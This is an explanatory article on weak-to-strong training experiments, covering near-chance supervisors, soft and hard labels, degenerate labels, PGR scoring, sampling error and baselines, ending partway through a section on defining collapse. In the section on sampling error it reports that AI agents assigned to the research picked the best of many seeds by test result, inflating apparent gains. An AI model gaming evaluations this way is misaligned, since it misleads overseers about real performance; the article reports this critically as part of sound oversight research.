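# Weak-to-strong training with the smallest language-model supervisors: when the gains disappear

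## How does a small model supervise a larger one in these experiments?

Weak-to-strong training is an experimental method in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A small language model, the *supervisor*, labels a set of examples. Researchers then train a much larger language model, the *student*, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They want to know whether the student ends up more accurate than the supervisor.

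Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. People train today's chatbots partly by judging their answers, which works as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. The study's premise is that they will not always be able to. Nobody had a system far more capable than its overseers to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the more capable system.

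A supervisor can be so small that its labels are barely better than guesses. The student then gains almost nothing over the supervisor on some tasks but still gains a fair amount on others. What counts as a gain depends on how researchers set up the training and score the results.

### Pretraining, finetuning and the classification head

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. After each error, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, writes in its description of GPT-2 that pretraining gives a model an inner representation of English that is useful for later tasks.

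Finetuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of one task. A language model's final layer normally gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, but a classification task needs a different final layer. Burns and colleagues replaced the original with a classification head, a small layer with two outputs, one for each class. They initialized the head with the original layer's weights for the tokens "0" and "1", rather than with random numbers.

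The method might work because a large pretrained model may already represent the distinction that a task depends on. The supervisor's labels would then only have to identify that distinction, and even poor labels might be enough. But finetuning on those labels trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's answers, and a student that did so perfectly would repeat all of the supervisor's errors.

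### Three training runs

For text classification, Burns and colleagues used 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and converted them all into yes-or-no questions. For instance, a multiple-choice science question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. The true label is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if not. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question and balanced the classes in the test data, so guessing scores 50% on every dataset.

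They then split each dataset in half. They kept items that share a question or premise in the same half, so that the supervisor wouldn't train on one version of a question and label another.

Researchers start by finetuning the small pretrained model, the supervisor, on the first half of the data with the true labels. The finetuned model then predicts the answers for the second half, and those predictions are the *weak labels*.

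Researchers finetune the large pretrained model, the student, on the second half of the data after replacing every true label with a weak label.

For comparison, researchers do a third run in which they finetune another copy of the same large model on true labels. This copy's score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when the labels are good. All three models answer the same test questions, and the researchers mark their responses against the true answers.

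Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs (two passes over the data) in batches of 32 examples. They also used early stopping, choosing when to stop based on how often the student agreed with the weak labels on examples set aside from training. Using true labels for this check gave better students, but Burns and colleagues treated it as a diagnostic and called it cheating, because true labels would not be available in the situation the experiment imitates.

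Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the students' answers against the true ones many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the text datasets out of that work.

### Soft and hard labels

The text-classification runs used soft weak labels. A *soft label* is the supervisor's probability for each class, while a *hard label* is only its top choice. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, the soft label is 0.55 for "yes" and 0.45 for "no", and the hard label is "yes".

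The difference shows up in what the student's training rewards. The usual training loss is cross-entropy. If q is the label's probability for "yes" and p is the student's, the loss on one example is

−[ q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p) ]

and it is smallest when p equals q. With the soft label the student does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.55, hardly a commitment at all. With the hard label q is 1, and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so the student learns to be certain about something that the supervisor was close to tossing a coin over. Soft labels therefore carry information about the supervisor's doubt that hard labels discard. They do not by themselves protect the student from errors, though: a student that matched every soft label exactly would also have the same top choice as the supervisor every time.

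Hard labels are a natural choice when the supervisor has to write an answer. In the chess experiments of the same study, Burns and colleagues always used the small model's most likely move as the label for each puzzle. The chess runs also differed in training for five epochs without early stopping. For reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, they went back to soft labels but trained for a single epoch, in batches of 220 and again without early stopping. Comparing tasks within the 2023 study therefore also involves comparing training recipes to some extent.

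Later groups have followed the text-classification recipe to varying degrees. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stays close to it and builds on OpenAI's published code. It uses at most 20,000 examples per task, split in half, with soft labels, a two-output head, two epochs and batches of 32. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, made more changes, training for three epochs and using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Its default student also trained with a *confidence loss*, an extra term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. Because of these changes, EleutherAI's "standard" student is not quite the same as the plain student of 2023.

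### Scoring the student

The simplest measure is the *absolute gain*, the student's score minus the supervisor's, in percentage points. Burns and colleagues mainly report a second one, *performance gap recovered* or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor has 70% accuracy, its student has 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the absolute gain is 78 − 70 = 8 points. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 90 − 70 = 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 8/20, or 40%.

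A PGR of 0 means that the student only matches its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 (or 100%) means that it does as well when trained on weak labels as when trained on true ones. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR, and one that beats the ceiling has a PGR above 1. The score can mislead when the gap in the denominator is small.

PGR also depends on the performance measure used to compute it. Burns and colleagues used accuracy and reported the median PGR over their text datasets. EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the threshold that separates the two classes. A supervisor that ranks examples fairly well but answers "yes" to nearly all of them can therefore look respectable on ROC AUC and close to useless on accuracy, so PGRs from the two studies aren't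 directly comparable.

### The 2023 study as a starting point

Training one model on another's outputs was already common before 2023, but the teacher was usually the more capable of the two. In the exceptions that Burns and colleagues discuss, the student was at least as capable as the teacher, but it started from random weights and also had true labels to learn from. Their 2023 study introduced the combination of a much weaker supervisor and a strong pretrained student that received no true labels. Later work still treats the study as the origin of the problem; *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for example, opens by crediting it with the setup. Some papers cite the study as 2024 because Burns and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version at a machine-learning conference that year.

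The 2023 methods are no longer the best available. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used plain finetuning on weak labels as one of several baselines. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents working on the same problem found a method that reached 0.97 within five more days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' most effective method brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with the company's production training infrastructure. The 2023 results are therefore not a limit on what a weak supervisor can achieve, but it is unclear how well the newer results generalize beyond the small models used to obtain them.

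### What "GPT-2-level" means

In the most quoted result of the 2023 study, a "GPT-2-level" model supervises GPT-4. The phrase is only a comparison to GPT-2. Burns and colleagues state that none of their models is the actual GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and that all of them share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the study, uses the same phrase for its small model.

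The study ranks its models by pretraining compute, which grows by a factor of about ten million from the smallest model to GPT-4. To estimate the smallest model's size, EleutherAI assumes that training text grows in proportion to parameters and that GPT-4 has around 2 trillion parameters. Under the first assumption, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the smallest model would have about 600 million parameters, in the same range as the real GPT-2. This is a rough estimate, and both assumptions could be well off.

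The real GPT-2 is a set of four public models, listed in NVIDIA's software documentation at 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. People who write "GPT-2" without a size often mean the smallest, which is named "gpt2" in the public model libraries, but the largest has twelve times as many parameters.

Later experiments mostly use open models, whose sizes are known:

| Supervisor | Parameters | Student | Student's size relative to supervisor | Source |
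|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M to 1.5B, by version | Qwen-14B | about 9 to 113 times | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* |
| Qwen-1.8B | 1.8B | Qwen-14B | about 8 times | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5B | Llama 3 8B | 16 times | EleutherAI |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 0.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 times | Wen and colleagues |

### Small, far behind, or close to guessing

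Discussions of "tiny" or "very weak" supervisors conflate three properties that don't always occur together: few parameters, much less compute than the student, and accuracy close to chance.

Some papers define weakness by the number of parameters, which depends only on the supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026), for example, classifies models as weak or strong by size, regardless of the task.

The compute gap depends on the sizes of both the supervisor and the student. Qwen1.5-0.5B is a small supervisor by current standards, but Llama 3 8B is only 16 times its size, which is a compute gap of roughly 250-fold by EleutherAI's approximation. The widest gap in the 2023 study was in the millions. EleutherAI cautions that its negative results on changes to the training might not hold for larger models. We can learn about small supervisors from an experiment that pairs a half-billion-parameter supervisor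 with a student of four or eight billion parameters, but we can learn rather little about large compute gaps.

Accuracy belongs to the supervisor and the task together. A *near-chance supervisor* is one whose accuracy on the task is only slightly above that of guessing. On a balanced yes-or-no dataset that might mean 52%. In chess, where a position usually offers dozens of legal moves, a supervisor that finds the right move 20% of the time is far better than guessing, however poor the figure looks. And a model with few parameters can be well above chance. Wen and colleagues picked their half-billion-parameter supervisor partly because it beat random guessing on all their tasks. EleutherAI had to set aside four datasets because every model, the half-billion-parameter supervisor among them, scored above 0.999 on ROC AUC. (Scores that high may owe more to how the datasets were prepared than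 to any mastery of ethics or science questions.)

In the 2023 experiments, when the student is held fixed, a smaller supervisor from the same series has fewer parameters, a wider compute gap with the student, and, on most tasks, lower accuracy. If the student's gain then shrinks, the comparison alone does not show which of these three differences is responsible.

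## What do the labels of a near-chance supervisor look like?

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and gets 520 right. Very different sets of labels fit that accuracy of 52%. The supervisor might answer "yes" to almost everything. It might answer "yes" whenever the text is long. Or it might make errors all over the place and be right slightly more often than wrong. With invented numbers, the counts could look like this:

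| Supervisor's behavior | "Yes", truth yes | "Yes", truth no | "No", truth yes | "No", truth no | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always "yes" | 500 | 480 | 0 | 20 | 520 |
| "Yes" if the text is long | 260 | 240 | 240 | 260 | 520 |
| Scattered errors | 260 | 240 | 240 | 260 | 520 |

Each row is a confusion matrix, a count of answers by true class and predicted class. The top row is easy to recognize because the supervisor answers "yes" 980 times out of 1,000. Labels like these, which hardly depend on the input, are *degenerate labels*. The other two rows have identical counts, so they can only be told apart by looking at the questions. A supervisor that labels by question length gets every short question wrong when the answer is "yes" and every long question wrong when the answer is "no", while scattered errors follow no such pattern.

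### How a small model comes to give one answer

A supervisor trained on true labels can still give every input the same label. If it finds nothing in the text that predicts the answer, it minimizes cross-entropy by giving every input the same probability of "yes", equal to the share of "yes" in its training data. If that share is 53%, the probability is 0.53 and the top choice is always "yes". With perfectly balanced data, the best probability is 0.5, and something as trivial as the last few training batches may decide which side of 0.5 the model ends up on. This is a deduction from the loss function, not an experimental finding.

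In the code that Burns and colleagues released with their study, an untrained model gives every input the same label. The classification head starts with all its weights at zero (the original experiments used the weights for "0" and "1" instead), so every input initially gets a probability of exactly 0.5 for each class. The code resolves ties in favor of class 0, so the model answers "no" to everything. A supervisor that learns almost nothing can therefore easily produce degenerate labels.

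Finetuning can also produce a model that gives every input the same answer, even when the model is capable of doing the task well. Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, finetuned the language model RoBERTa-large with ten random seeds and otherwise identical settings. On COPA, a two-class dataset, some runs succeeded and others failed. Plain finetuning averaged 74.7%, with a standard deviation of almost 16 points. In one failed run, the model assigned every input to the same class.

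Bui and Wang attribute this to gradients that cancel out. A gradient is the direction in which an example would push the model's parameters. When a model favors one class, the examples it already gets right push it further that way and the examples it gets wrong push it back. If the two roughly balance, the parameters hardly move, even though many answers are still wrong. In a failed run, the gradients of correctly and wrongly classified examples pointed in opposing directions in 90% of training steps, and strongly so in over 30%. After a collapse, the model's internal representations of different inputs had become nearly identical, so the classification head had nothing left to separate them by. (Bui and Wang call this a "collapsed state". Their "degenerate solution" is something else, a model whose answers vary but which has not learned the task.)

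*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), an earlier study of another model, also linked failed runs to vanishing gradients early in training and ruled out small datasets as the explanation. Neither study used GPT-2 or weak labels. They show that a finetuned model can end up giving the same answer to every input, but not how often this happens to the supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments.

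### Shallow cues and faint signals

The text-length cue was an invented example, but BoolQ, one of the 22 text datasets in the 2023 study, has a real shallow cue. Clark, Lee and colleagues (*BoolQ*, 2019) built the dataset from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. They trained a large version of BERT on the passages alone. Even without the questions, it reached 66.7% accuracy, against 62.2% for always answering "yes". Clark and colleagues suggest that plainly factual passages, like the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, may tend to have "yes" as the answer.

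A small model that can't follow the question could well rely on patterns of this sort. Some cues are too weak to help even such a model. For example, the answer is more likely to be "yes" when more of the question's words appear in the passage, but simple classifiers that used word overlap did not beat always answering "yes". Even when the question and passage share no words, "yes" is the more common answer, at 51%, so word overlap alone never gives a reason to answer "no".

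What a student learns from cue-driven labels depends partly on the student. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) considers a case where very coarse rules supply the labels. A student that represents a text only by which words occur in it reproduces the rules' labels and does not improve on them. The paper argues from this case that the student's representations and the details of training both matter, so a pretrained student might do better with the same labels.

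Scattered errors can arise when a small model has learned a little of the real distinction along with accidents of its training data, such as a name that occurred mostly in questions answered "yes". In the ideal case, the errors are unrelated to the input, and the labels are far more useful than their accuracy suggests. If each hard label is right with probability 0.52, a student that can tell the classes apart minimizes its expected loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.52 when the true class is "yes" and 0.48 when it is "no". The more probable answer is correct in both cases, so with enough data the student would classify every input correctly.

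Learning from near-chance labels is much harder with limited data. OpenAI's released code gives the student up to 10,000 labels by default. At 52% accuracy, about 5,200 of them are right and 4,800 are wrong, and the student has to detect that surplus of 400 among other patterns that happen to correlate with the labels. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* analyzes a simplified model in which the supervisor's labels approach random guessing, and still finds two distinct phases for the student. So knowing that the labels are nearly random isn't enough to predict how the student will do.

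Actual weak labels are probably not close to the ideal case. Burns and colleagues call the errors in their labels "instance-dependent", meaning that they depend on the input, and consider them much harder to handle than uniform noise. They also simulated different types of error to see which ones students imitate.

### What a student learns from a constant label

Suppose the supervisor gives every input the same soft label c, its probability for "yes". Cross-entropy is lowest when the student's own probability p matches the label, which here means p = c. The derivative of the loss L on one input confirms this:

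dL/dp = (p − c) / [ p · (1 − p) ]

Suppose the supervisor gives every example the same soft label, a probability c of "yes". If the student's probability of "yes" is p, its loss on each example falls as p rises toward c and increases once p passes c, so the loss on every example is lowest when p equals c. The total loss is the average over all examples, so no student can get a lower loss on these labels than one that outputs c for everything. A constant hard label of "yes" is the case in which c is 1.

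If c is above 0.5, this student answers "yes" to every test question, so its accuracy is the share of test questions whose correct answer is "yes", which is 50% on balanced test data. The supervisor also scores 50%, so the absolute gain is zero, and so is the PGR as long as the ceiling is above 50%. The student may know a lot about the subject from pretraining, but the labels contain no information about which distinction it should learn.

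The derivation describes the result of training to completion. A student whose head starts from the weights for "0" and "1" may rank the inputs usefully before any finetuning, and could keep some of that ranking if training stops early. The argument also applies to reward modeling when the supervisor gives every response the same score.

### Hardening labels close to 0.5

A perfectly constant soft label is an extreme case. More plausibly, a near-chance supervisor gives slightly different probabilities that all fall on the same side of 0.5. Take one whose probabilities for "yes" all lie between 0.51 and 0.53:

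| Question | Probability of "yes" | Hard label | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.530 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.526 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.522 | yes | no |
| D | 0.518 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.514 | yes | no |
| F | 0.510 | yes | no |

Hardening these labels, or keeping only the top choice, turns every one into "yes", with an accuracy of 50%, and a student trained on the hard labels is back in the constant-label case with c = 1. The soft labels still contain a ranking. With a cut-off of 0.516 instead of 0.5, the supervisor would answer "yes" to A, B, C and D and "no" to E and F, and get five out of six right. (A real near-chance supervisor would probably rank the questions much less well.)

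Soft labels preserve this ranking, but learning it barely lowers the student's loss. A student that outputs 0.52 for everything has a loss of about 0.69 per example, and matching each label exactly would lower that by at most 0.0002. The student might still learn the ranking, since Adam, the optimizer in OpenAI's released code, rescales small gradients, but larger accidental patterns in the data could easily outweigh it.

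A student could separate the true classes perfectly and still be no more accurate than chance. The average soft label is about 0.525 for the three "yes" questions and 0.515 for the three "no" questions. A student that gave each group its average label would be above 0.5 on every question, so it would answer "yes" to all six and score 50%. Its accuracy would improve only if someone moved the cut-off or if the training pushed the student away from the labels. The confidence loss in OpenAI's code, for example, picks a new cut-off for the student's predictions in each batch.

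Keeping the soft labels therefore seems better than hardening them, though it does not fully solve the problem. The theoretical analysis of tasks with several labels in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* also supports using logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities) as weak supervision when they are available.

### Why ROC AUC can reveal a hidden ranking

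ROC AUC, which EleutherAI uses in place of accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores. The table has nine pairs of a "yes" question and a "no" question, and the supervisor gives the "yes" question the higher probability in eight of them. The exception is the pair of C and D, where C ranks higher. The supervisor's ROC AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, although its accuracy is 50%. The student that gave each class its average label would have a ROC AUC of 1, also with an accuracy of 50%.

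A supervisor that assigns every example the same probability has a ROC AUC of 0.5, because every comparison between a positive and a negative example is a tie, and a tie counts as half. ROC AUC can therefore distinguish this supervisor from one whose probabilities carry some information but all fall on the same side of 0.5. Both have 50% accuracy on balanced data.

ROC AUC has limits too. A length rule and a faint true signal can produce the same value, because ROC AUC depends only on how the questions are ranked, whatever produced the ranking. A good ranking also doesn't help a student that receives only the hard labels. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training the student. With a supervisor like the one in the table, hardening those labels at 0.5 would turn them all into "yes", and ROC AUC can't be computed without some "no" labels.

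### A majority class of 62%

So far the classes have been balanced, but in BoolQ's original training data 62.31% of the answers are "yes", according to Clark and colleagues. Always answering "yes" scores 62.17% on the development set and 62.31% on the test set. A supervisor that has learned only the more common answer therefore seems 12 points better than a coin toss, though it would score 50% on a balanced version of the same questions.

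Burns and colleagues guarded against this. If one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples of that class until both were equally common. This rule would remove about 2,300 "yes" questions from BoolQ's 9,400 training questions.

However, the rule doesn't prevent degenerate labels. It leaves a dataset with 54% "yes" answers unchanged. A supervisor that learns only this share will output 0.54 for every example, so every hard label will be "yes". Because the test data is balanced, such a supervisor scores 50% and won't be mistaken for a better one.

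The released code doesn't apply the rule to BoolQ. It loads the dataset with its original class shares and tests on the original development set, where always answering "yes" scores 62%. For SciQ, a set of science questions, the code shows either the right answer or a wrong one with equal probability, so the classes are roughly equal. Burns and colleagues warn that the code does not use exactly the same settings as their study. If GPT-2 supervisors trained with this code score 64% on both datasets, the SciQ supervisor is well above chance, but the BoolQ supervisor barely beats always answering "yes".

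### What researchers have observed

It is hard to find published label counts or confusion matrices for supervisors of GPT-2's size, or direct reports of a student copying such a supervisor's majority-class labels. Burns and colleagues report how often students agree with their supervisors when the supervisor is right and when it is wrong, but they don't break these figures down by class. High agreement on the supervisor's mistakes could mean that both models label every question "yes", that both follow the same cue, or that the student has learned some less obvious pattern in the supervisor's errors.

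There is therefore little evidence that gains are missing because students copy majority-class labels. According to the derivation, such copying is the expected result when the labels are constant, and the collapsed RoBERTa run confirms that finetuned models can end up giving constant answers. But there is no count of how often the smallest supervisors do so.

There is also evidence that small models can score well above chance. Clark and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's first GPT, a 12-layer predecessor of GPT-2, on BoolQ, and it averaged 72.9% over five runs, almost 11 points above always answering "yes". They had to tune the training settings to get the best results, so a supervisor trained with default settings might do worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses GPT-2-Base, with an accuracy of 90.95%, to supervise larger GPT-2 models.

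The missing counts would be easy to produce, because OpenAI's released code saves the true, hard and soft labels for every example the supervisor labels. Its results summary contains only accuracy, but anyone who reruns the code could count the share of "yes" among the hard labels, compute the ROC AUC of the soft labels, and check whether the errors correlate with a simple feature such as text length.

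## When has a gain vanished, and when does only the score say so?

Absolute gain and performance gap recovered (PGR) can point in opposite directions on the same experiment. Suppose a student gets five more questions right per hundred than its supervisor. If the supervisor scores 52% and the ceiling is 90%, the gap is 38 points and the PGR is 5/38, or 13%. If the supervisor scores 80% with the same ceiling, the gap is 10 points and the same improvement gives a PGR of 50%. A one-point gain can also give a PGR of 50%, provided that the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor:

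| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Absolute gain | PGR | Share of the distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 57% | 90% | 5 points | 13% | 10% |
| 80% | 85% | 90% | 5 points | 50% | 25% |
| 52% | 53% | 54% | 1 point | 50% | 2% |

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) argues that raw gains are misleading because a model with a lower starting score gains more points for the same effort. It therefore divides each gain by the distance to a perfect score, as in the last column. That distance is rarely tiny, but the measure penalizes the student for errors it would make even with true labels. PGR avoids this by using the ceiling instead of a perfect score, but it becomes unreliable when the ceiling is low.

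The arithmetic also affects trends in PGR. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) stops training an image-classifying supervisor at different points and finds a high PGR when the supervisor is close to the 74% ceiling and a low one when it is far below. Part of that pattern would appear even if every student gained the same number of points, because the same gain is a larger share of a smaller gap, though worse supervisors may well be worse teachers too.

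### Sampling error

Test accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the measured score will be within about 3 points of the true one 95% of the time. On such a test, a one-point difference between student and supervisor could easily be due to chance. For a test with only 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points. The 2023 chess test had 5,000 puzzles, so its standard error was at most 0.7 points.

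The student and the supervisor answer the same questions, so researchers can compare them question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. On yes-or-no questions, only the ones where the two models disagree affect the gain. If they disagree on a share d of the questions and the gain is g (both as fractions), the standard error of the gain is

√( (d − g²) / n )

Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions. A one-point gain then means the student is right on 55 of the 100 and the supervisor on 45. A fair coin comes up heads at least 55 times in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of any gain. A one-point gain would reach two standard errors with about 4,000 questions, or about 12,000 if the models disagreed on 30% of them.

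These formulas assume that items are independent, but in many of the 2023 text datasets a right and a wrong answer to the same question appear as separate items. If a model always gets both items of a pair right or both wrong, 1,000 items give no more information than 500 would, and the standard error rises to 2.2 points. A supervisor that always answers "yes" gets exactly one item right in every pair, so it scores exactly 50% with no sampling error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to handle a similar problem, in which one question appears in several paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, a standard error reported as 1.6 points should be between 2.6 and 4 points.

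Training also adds noise, because a different random seed produces a different student. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) account for this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* by training with five seeds and resampling both the test questions and the trained models to compute confidence intervals.

Picking the best of several runs turns this noise into an apparent gain. If ten students all have a true accuracy of 52%, and their measured scores vary independently by 1.6 points, the best score will on average be 2.4 points too high. With a supervisor at 52% and a ceiling of 54%, that is a PGR of 120%. The AI agents that Wen and colleagues assigned to weak-to-strong training did something like this. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test result and used it to train the next generation.

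### When the gap is small

The PGR divides any error in the student's score by the gap. A 1.6-point error shifts the PGR by 4 points when the gap is 38 points, by 16 when it is 10, and by 80 when it is 2.

Published figures show the same effect. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 77.5 ± 0.9% for one student, which corresponds to a PGR of 42.1 ± 4.2%. With the ceiling at 89.8%, these numbers imply that the supervisor's accuracy is about 68.6%, which leaves a gap of 21 points. Dividing the student's error of 0.9 points by that gap gives roughly 4.2%, the reported error on the PGR. That error therefore seems to include only the variation in the student's score, not in the supervisor's or the ceiling's. The omission matters little when the gap is 21 points, but it would matter if the gap were two points.

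To see why, keep the supervisor at 52% and the student at 53%, and let only the measured ceiling change:

| Measured ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 55.6% | 3.6 points | 28% |
| 54.0% | 2.0 points | 50% |
| 52.4% | 0.4 points | 250% |
| 51.5% | −0.5 points | −200% |

Raising the ceiling by one standard error lowers the PGR from 50% to 28%, and lowering it by the same amount raises the PGR to 250%. If the ceiling is 51.5%, the PGR is negative even though the student still beats its supervisor. A student that is worse than both its supervisor and the ceiling can also have a high PGR. For example, if the supervisor scores 52%, the ceiling 51% and the student 50%, the PGR is (−2)/(−1), or 200%.

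*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls PGR "invalid" when the supervisor beats the ceiling, and prints a dash instead. Its ceilings on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, are very low, between 7.4% and 12.6%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling can't be wider than the ceiling, so each point of gain adds at least 8 points of PGR, and at least 13 with the lowest ceiling.

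A PGR slightly above 1 is not necessarily a sign of error, because the ceiling is the score of one trained model, and another could easily score a little higher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) says only that the PGR "usually" lies between 0 and 1. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, reports the distance to the ceiling in points instead of as a ratio. With one of its methods, the students finish on average 0.11 points above the ceiling on the kind of data they trained on, which is more naturally read as a tie than a win.

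### What a median conceals

A median over many datasets protects against the extreme PGRs that small gaps produce. A few such values can distort a mean, and EleutherAI had to cut some extremely low ones off one of its graphs. But the median of 22 datasets, which the 2023 study reports, depends only on the middle two values. If ten datasets showed no gain and the other twelve had a PGR of 50%, the median would be 50%. If twelve showed no gain and ten had a PGR of 80%, the median would be zero.

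The result also depends on whether you take the median before or after calculating PGR. If the three cases in the first table are three datasets, their PGRs are 13%, 50% and 50%, so the median PGR is 50%. But the median scores are 52% for the supervisor, 57% for the student and 90% for the ceiling, which give a PGR of 13%. Graphs of median accuracy and median PGR from the same experiment can therefore leave quite different impressions.

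Burns and colleagues also plot the accuracies for each dataset separately, so readers can look for flat curves. But they replaced the dataset names with numbers in random order, so the plots don't show whether a flat curve belongs to BoolQ or to a set of science questions.

Counting the datasets that improved ignores the size of the changes. EleutherAI's confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1% of the time. But EleutherAI's tests, which account for the size of the differences, gave p-values of .135 and .079. The few losses must have been large compared with most of the wins.

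### Baselines for a claim of gain

Chance accuracy depends on the task format. It is 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options. Hase and colleagues put it at 0% on GSM8K, where the model must write out a number. If the classes are unequal, as in BoolQ and StrategyQA, the baseline is the share of the larger class. That share is 53.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions.

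Other shortcuts can be harder to spot. Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most frequent answer to a math problem in their dataset was often correct. Choosing that answer can score well without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge.

Chance and majority-class baselines don't show what the student could do before it saw any weak labels. For that, researchers can measure its *zero-shot* score, from a prompt with only an instruction and the question, or its *few-shot* score, from a prompt that also includes some solved examples. The two can be very far apart. Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b, an open model with 70 billion parameters:

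| Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 85.9% | 91.8% |
| MMLU (science and math subjects) | 48.3% | 56.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 70.0% |
| GSM8K | 4.8% | 56.2% |

Eight worked examples are very unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic, so its zero-shot score of 4.8% on GSM8K probably reflects a prompt that failed to bring out what it could already do. A weak-to-strong student that reached 30% would look impressive next to that score but poor next to the 56.2% the model reached with the examples. A low zero-shot score is a weak baseline unless someone has worked hard on the prompt. Wen and colleagues, for example, used a prompt that Anthropic had already optimized for its own pretrained models.

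Few-shot prompts with true answers give the model information that a weak-to-strong student never gets. Burns and colleagues also tried prompts whose examples used the supervisor's labels, which is a fairer comparison.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* adds another baseline, the strong model finetuned directly on the available true labels. If this baseline outperforms the student, there is no practical reason to use a supervisor. In the 2023 design, it would probably be close to the ceiling because the two halves of each dataset are about the same size. It is more informative when true labels are scarce.

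### Better than the supervisor, worse than before

A student can beat its supervisor and still have lost accuracy in training. Suppose the supervisor scores 52%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 70% zero-shot. Finetuning on the weak labels pulls the student toward the supervisor's answers, and its score drops to 60%. It still has an absolute gain of 8 points over the supervisor and a PGR of 21%, which look like modest success even though training lowered its accuracy by 10 points.

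Neither measure can detect this, because neither includes the student's starting point. Hase and colleagues, who train models on easy questions and test them on hard ones, use a ratio that does. Their *supervision gap recovered* takes the model's own zero-shot score as the floor:

(trained on easy data − zero-shot) / (trained on hard data − zero-shot)

Substituting the student's 60% for the score after easy training and the 90% ceiling for the score after hard training gives (60 − 70)/(90 − 70), or −50%. Hase and colleagues consider the choice of floor important when an untrained strong model far outperforms a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments. But the ratio is no steadier than PGR. On 427 hard StrategyQA questions, it was 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±93 points.

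In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), finetuning on weak labels left models substantially less accurate than the base model in one task, and the loss grew as the labels got worse. In the 2023 chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors also fell below their own zero-shot scores. This damage is easy to miss when the supervisor is near chance, because almost any student will still beat a supervisor that scores 52%.

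### A working definition of collapse

The word "collapse" could describe any of four outcomes, here with invented scores:

| Outcome | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Student before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absolute gain | 52% | 52% | 90% | 50% |
| Low PGR with a real gain | 52% | 57% | 90% | 50% |
| Student below its own untrained score | 52% | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Ceiling near chance | 52% | 53% | 54% | 50% |

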